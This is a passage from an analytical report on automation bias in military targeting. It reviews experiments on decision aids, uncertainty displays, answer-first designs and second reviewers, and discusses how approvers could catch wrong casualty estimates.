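The ability to check the advice probably explains much of the remaining difference. People relied on what they saw when they could compare an aircraft with a guide or watch a person take out a phone, but followed the robot when they had only a faint memory of a symbol. However, these studies also differed in other ways, and the evidence within each study is weaker. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers on AI advice only about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Blurring the Australian video made more participants say that the labels had influenced them, but it did not measurably change what they did.

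For impact previews, this factor may matter more than any other. An approver can compare the label "military truck" with live video, but cannot look at a street and see how far fragments will fly or how many people are asleep in a flat. Someone who would notice a wrong label on a truck might accept a wrong casualty estimate, because nothing on the screen contradicts it. None of the experiments described here tested this directly.

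Higher stakes seem to make people reluctant to do harm on a machine's advice, which is different from distrusting the machine in general. In the Israeli study, the preference for human analysts was strongest when the expected collateral damage was high. Participants in the drone task also believed the stakes were high, and they still followed the robot most of the time, but they were less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse. So people might be harder to persuade when an algorithm advises them to attack than when it advises them to hold fire.

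This would make some errors in a preview more dangerous than others. If the software wrongly labels a civilian car as a military target, an approver's reluctance to kill gives the people inside some protection. But if it wrongly predicts that a strike will harm nobody, the error removes the reason for reluctance. The Israeli study fits this concern, since participants resisted the software less when expected harm was low.

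Expertise could help because people who know the task can spot wrong advice, or because people who know AI may have a better idea of when to doubt it. The cadets had both advantages over the public, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also can't show how experienced commanders would behave. A colonel who has approved hundreds of strikes may recognize a bad file immediately, or may have stopped looking closely after learning that the software is nearly always right.

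Whether people answer before they see the advice may also matter. People who answer first may keep their answer because changing it means admitting a mistake. Those who see the advice first have no answer to defend, and may notice mainly the evidence that supports the advice. In targeting, analysts and approvers often see the advice first, because they look at a truck only after the software has drawn a box around it. None of these studies compared the two orders, so the rates from the aircraft and drone tasks might have been higher or lower if participants had seen the advice first.

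Asking for a first answer also shows researchers how each person reacts to the advice. Suppose a wrong label leads ten gunners in a hundred to make a mistake, but makes ten others look more carefully and avoid a mistake they would have made. Average accuracy stays the same, so the label seems to have no effect. The Australian experiment could not have detected this because participants gave only one answer per clip.

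Time pressure is the most heavily emphasized factor in wartime testimony, but these experiments provide the least evidence about it. Participants in the drone task saw the pictures very briefly but could then take as long as they liked to decide. Many Australian participants felt no urgency, and some found the 20-second clips too long. In the aircraft task, participants had 7 or 10 seconds for their first answer, but the time limit was only one of the things that made some rounds harder. None of the published results separates the effect of having less time from the effect of seeing less.

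The algorithms in these tasks were also wrong far more often than a useful military system would be. About half of the advice in the aircraft and drone tasks was wrong, as were half of the labels in the Australian clips. People who notice frequent errors become suspicious, as the Australian cadets did. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An approver who has seen 200 correct labels in a row may be more likely than any participant in these experiments to accept the next one, even if it is wrong.

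Feedback affects trust as well. The Australian participants could often see that a label was wrong, while the drone participants never learned which answers were right. Real approvers may be closer to the drone participants, because after bombing a building the military often does not find out who was inside. An approver can then keep trusting an algorithm that underestimated casualties, because nobody reports the error.

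Kahn and colleagues point out that their experiment measured only what happens when people act on wrong advice. Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an approver may stop looking for civilians after a search for protected places finds none near the target. The labels in the Australian clips could mislead a gunner only about objects on the screen, so they could not make anyone falsely confident that an unlisted warehouse had no family inside. To test for this kind of error, researchers would need to leave a danger out of the preview and see whether anyone found it.

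## Experiments on display formats and checking steps

In 1988, the display used by the crew of the *Vincennes* did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. To tell whether an approaching Iranian airliner was climbing or descending, the crew had to compare readings from different times, in their heads or on scratch pads, during combat. They thought it was descending towards the ship, but it was climbing away. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, blames the display, since investigators found nothing wrong with the system's software or hardware.

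Researchers have tested several changes to screens and procedures that might help people catch a bad prediction. Most of the experiments involve choosing missiles, identifying soldiers, monitoring aircraft or reading X-rays, so their results apply to impact previews only by inference.

### Redirecting a Tomahawk missile

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied computer recommendations while the US Navy was designing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. If a new target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher, an operator would have minutes to decide which missile to divert.

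In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain had 64 undergraduates each solve two problems using a printed table of missiles, targets and the time left to decide. The students had about 90 minutes of training and passed a qualifying quiz that six others failed. In only one of the problems, circles marked the computer's ranking of three candidate missiles, with a darker circle for a better fit. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because the algorithm could not take some intelligence into account.

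Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, which accounted for about 37% of the variation in decision time. They were just as fast when the ranking was wrong, even though it then conflicted with the intelligence. The ranking did not significantly affect overall accuracy, but students made significantly more errors when it was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain show the error counts only in a bar chart and give no error rates.

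This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems. The statistical test is meant for two answers from the same person, but each student saw only one kind of ranking, right or wrong. The students given the wrong ranking also had to consider the extra intelligence, and some may have made mistakes because they overlooked it, whatever the computer recommended. A group given the same extra intelligence but no ranking would have separated the two causes.

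Cummings and Guerlain used a ten-level scale of automation, from no assistance at level 1 to a computer that ignores the human at level 10. After the experiment, they chose level 7 for finding the missiles that could reach the target, at which the software does the work and then informs the operator. They chose level 1 for the final decision, so the software makes no recommendation. Software is good at checking fuel and warheads across 128 missiles, but it may lack data about another target that is about to appear.

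They also cite an experiment in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. The experimenters recommended displays that present information instead of telling the user what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable. A casualty estimate presents information, while a ranked list of weapons comes closer to an instruction. Users may treat a green light based on estimated occupancy, like the one reported in Gaza, as an instruction even though it looks like information.

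### Does the interface act as a moral buffer?

Cummings also argues that an interface can make it easier to cause harm by acting as a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. A screen or an automated recommendation can be a buffer of this kind. She set out the idea in a 2004 article, *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*, and developed it in 2006.

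The argument has three premises: people harm others more readily from a distance, a screen increases the emotional distance, and people tend to treat a computer as an authority or an independent agent. If all three are true, operators may feel less responsible for a strike and deliberate less carefully before approving it.

For the first premise, Cummings relies partly on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. She reports that 35% refused when the other person was in a remote place, compared with 70% when that person was in sight. In Milgram's account, the 70% comes from a version in which participants had to hold the person's hand on a metal plate. When the person was only in the same room, 60% refused. Cummings also cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who found virtually no refusals to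 fire from long range but many in hand-to-hand combat, though bomber crews and infantry soldiers differ in many ways besides distance.

The evidence for the third premise includes interviews with 29 male computer science students, who tended to hold computers partly responsible for computer errors. That finding concerns blame after a mistake, not whether people kill more readily when a computer advises it. Cummings presents the moral buffer as a possibility and writes that researchers understand little about how people's sense of moral responsibility changes when they work together through computers. None of the studies she draws on compared different interfaces for the same weapon.

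Later experiments support some parts of the argument and count against others. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2021) asked 2,204 people in five experiments whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target if the bombing would also kill a bystander. More than twice as many endorsed the bombing when they did not know who the bystander was as when they knew the bystander was an innocent civilian. A display that does not identify the people near a target could therefore make a strike easier to approve, although these experiments did not test displays.

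In contrast, participants in the Israeli study of a replica targeting system were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software. This is evidence against the idea that a computer's authority makes killing easier. It provides little evidence about the effect of distance, since neither group was near the target. Roblyer's participants also became much less supportive of a strike after reading the casualty estimate, which suggests that a screen can make the victims feel closer as well as hide them.

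Researchers could test the argument directly by asking two groups whether to approve the same strike, with the same casualty estimate, but showing one group live video of the street and the other a map with symbols. They would then compare how many people approved, how long they took to decide and how responsible they felt.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Soldiers can carry a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser signal to a possible target. If the target is a friend with a working helmet transponder, the transponder replies. The device gets no reply from an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

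Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested such an aid with 24 people in a simulation and told half of them how reliable it was. They measured sensitivity (how well people distinguish enemies from friends) and response bias (how ready people are to shoot when unsure). Researchers can calculate the best response bias for a given level of reliability and compare it with people's actual bias.

Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability for themselves. Those who knew its true reliability relied on it more appropriately, according to *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of the Canadian research programme that included this experiment. People who trusted the aid more also relied on it more. But their beliefs about its reliability did not closely match their reliance, so correcting those beliefs may not be enough to change behaviour.

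The reliability figure also doesn't tell a soldier what silence means. Suppose that 20% of friendly transponders fail. If a patrol meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, ten friends and all 50 enemies send no reply, so the share of silent targets who are friends is:

10 ÷ (10 + 50) ≈ 17%

If the patrol meets 90 friends and ten enemies, the share is:

18 ÷ (18 + 10) ≈ 64%

A result of "no civilians detected" is more reassuring in an abandoned industrial area than in a district full of displaced families, even if the same sensor produced both results and is equally reliable in both places.

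Warnings can also fail when people have no way to act on them. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested 24 people with a display that showed friendly positions ten seconds late. Participants shot at friends more often with the delay and remained too ready to shoot even when they knew about the delay. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 metres in ten seconds, and the warning does not show which way they walked. Similarly, an approver who learns that an image is 80 days old has reason to doubt it but no newer information to use instead.

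Telling people about a machine's bias can even lead them to copy it. Justin Hollands told Motherboard, in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, that participants who knew about an automatic target detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. They also detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias, so following it was not necessarily a mistake.

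### Showing uncertainty on the screen

A display can show reliability as it changes, so users don't have to remember what someone told them in training. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared four displays for the friend-or-foe aid. Two used a pie chart and two used a mesh pattern that broke up as reliability fell. One version of each showed the target's identity and the aid's reliability in the same graphic, and the other showed them separately.

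People distinguished enemies from friends better with the mesh, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when one graphic showed both pieces of information. In a second experiment, in which participants saw still scenes only briefly, the mesh had an advantage only at lower reliability. Finger and Bisantz (2002) found something similar with radar contacts that might be hostile or friendly. Participants who saw only blurred icons did as well as those who saw numerical probabilities, and better on some measures.

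These results suggest that a warning works better as part of the symbol people are already looking at. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a system in which one design shows uncertainty about a target's identity in a label on the map, and another uses a dot that reveals details when the user hovers over it. The dot keeps the map clearer, but a hurried user may miss the details by not hovering over it.

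It is uncertain whether these findings apply to casualty estimates, because the experiments concern a choice between two identities and none tested a range of possible casualties. A blurred icon can show that a target is 70% likely to be hostile. Blurring a casualty estimate of 2 would show that the estimate is doubtful, but not whether the true number is more likely to be 0 or 15.

### One strike in three formats

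Suppose a force plans to bomb a target beside a house that is empty nine nights in ten. An extended family sleeps there on the other nights, and nobody knows whether they are there tonight. The casualty threshold is five. Staff could describe this strike in three ways.

| What the approver sees | What it hides |
|---|---|
| "Low" | The threshold, the number of people at risk and the possibility of a disaster |
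| "Expected casualties 2" | That two casualties are an unlikely result, and that the strike will probably harm either nobody or a whole family |
| "Most likely 0, with a 1 in 10 chance of 15 or more" | The average, the worst case and where the 1 in 10 came from |

If nobody comes to harm on the nine empty nights and exactly 15 people do on the tenth, the expected value of the third version is:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 15 = 1.5

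This is a minimum, because the display says "15 or more". If the family gatherings average 20 people, and the bomb would injure or kill everyone in the house, the expected value is:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2

The second and third versions are therefore consistent, but the approver could not work out the 2 from the third version alone. "Most likely 0" also allows for one or two casualties on some of the other nights, which would raise the average.

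If the target were instead a warehouse where two watchmen are always on duty and the bomb would certainly hit both, the expected value would also be two, so "low" and "expected casualties 2" would describe either strike. Over 100 strikes of either kind, the force would expect about 200 casualties. But observers could check whether the family is in the house tonight and postpone the strike if so, whereas checking on the watchmen would change nothing. Only the third format gives the approver a reason to ask for that check. A map of the bomb's reach, like those FAST-CD produced, would show that the house is in danger but not how often anyone sleeps there.

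The third format can also make a guess look more reliable than it is. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recommends extra scrutiny for predictions that don't rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. A prediction that the bomb will wreck the house may meet this standard, but the family's 1 in 10 chance may come from ten nights of observation, in which case one more visit would have doubled it.

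No known experiment has shown approvers the same strike in these three formats. The invented example shows what information each format contains, but not how approvers would respond to it. They might ignore a 1 in 10 chance, or refuse every strike whose display mentions 15 people.

### Answering before the machine does

A person who checks a machine should catch some of its errors, but this doesn't happen automatically. In *Automation*, a NASA-funded study by the psychologist Linda Skitka, people without a decision aid responded correctly to 83.68% of events, while people with an aid that was about 88% reliable scored 88.67%. The aid helped, but the people and the aid together did hardly better than the aid alone. If people had followed the aid whenever it was right and kept their unaided accuracy when it was wrong, they would have scored about 98%:

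0.88 + 0.12 × 0.8368 ≈ 0.98

This is an upper limit, because people do not know in advance when the aid is wrong.

One possible remedy is to ask for the person's own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which could be a problem for a military that wants its staff to use the software.

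Experts may react differently to answering before they see an AI's advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who read animal X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so answering first can lead people to keep a wrong answer as well as a right one. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

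Applying this to targeting requires some care, because an approver cannot estimate a blast radius by eye. It would make more sense to ask the approver how many people are probably in the building, what that estimate is based on and when someone last checked. If the approver writes "perhaps ten, no recent observation" and the software then displays zero, the difference is a reason to investigate before accepting either figure.

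### Explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on the tone of written reviews and on law-school admission test questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right. The extra source detail that closed the approval gap in the Israeli study may have had the same effect.

Limited time is another problem. In *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026) argue that common approaches to explaining AI are poorly suited to urgent work, including military operations. Their position paper is about headsets and similar displays, and doesn't report an experiment on the question. The argument applies more to dynamic targeting than to deliberate targeting, where staff may have days to read the supporting evidence.

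A useful explanation in an impact preview would show the assumptions that an approver can check. An approver who reads "Estimate zero, because the population table treats this shop as empty at night" might ask whether bakers are at work, but "Estimate zero, confidence high" gives the approver no assumption to check.

### A second reviewer

An experiment with simulated flights gives reason to doubt that adding a second person is an effective safeguard. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation did not report, and as likely to follow its wrong directions. Training about automation bias reduced how often participants followed wrong directions, but not how often they missed unreported problems.

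Cummings suggests that social loafing is one reason why more people may not help. People often make less effort in a group because they feel less responsible for the result. She proposes involving as few people as possible in each decision. This conflicts with adding a second reviewer, unless each person has a separate task and has to answer for it.

Holding people accountable may be more useful. In another flight simulation that Cummings describes, people who had to justify their strategies and results missed fewer problems, followed fewer wrong directions and performed better overall. Approvers could similarly be required to write down why the occupancy estimate was believable. But the experiment did not involve weapons, and officers might start pasting in the same sentence every time.

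A second reviewer also can't find an error that the file doesn't reveal. Suppose there are 100 bad predictions, and each reviewer misses 20 of them. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only four:

100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4

But suppose that ten of the errors are invisible because the file is out of date, and each reviewer misses ten of the other 90. Both would then miss about 11:

10 + 90 × (10/90) × (10/90) ≈ 11

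Giving the second reviewer a different source of information would help more than having them check the same file. The Dutch officers who reviewed the Hawija plan had no such source.

### What the checks cost

Cummings and Guerlain recommended leaving out the computer's ranking for the Tomahawk, but doing so gives up the time the ranking saves. Cummings accepts that less automation can mean more work for operators, but argues that the work keeps them engaged in the decision. The other remedies take time too. The table below uses the earlier example of 20 people on duty around the clock, who spend half their time reviewing 1,000 targets a day. They have 240 hours of review time a day, or about 14 minutes per target. The added minutes are invented.

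| Remedy | Added work | Hours a day | Share of review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver reads an explanation | 1 minute per target | 17 | 7% |
| Approver records a judgment first | 2 minutes per target | 33 | 14% |
| Analyst works out a range of casualties | 5 minutes per target | 83 | 35% |
| Second reviewer repeats every check | 14.4 minutes per target | 240 | 100% |
| Second reviewer checks a random 5% | 14.4 minutes for each of 50 targets | 12 | 5% |

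People also have to learn a new display, and the minutes in the table don't include that. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends consistent designs and clear notice to experienced users when something changes. An approver who has learned to read a faded icon as "old data" could make a serious mistake if an update uses it for "uncertain identity".

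If a force adds checks without adding staff or reducing the number of targets, each remaining task gets less time. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, describes a missile-planning experiment designed around the hypothesis that people rely more on automation when time is short. If that is right, adding a checking step could increase reliance on automation, even though the step is meant to reduce it.

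Requiring the extra checks only for strikes with high casualty estimates could save commanders time, but it would leave out files in which the estimate is wrongly low, such as the Hawija file, which had an estimate of zero casualties at night. Random checks would include some such files, though a 5% sample would have had only a one in 20 chance of including Hawija. Even then, the reviewer would have needed to ask how much explosive was in the factory to find the error.
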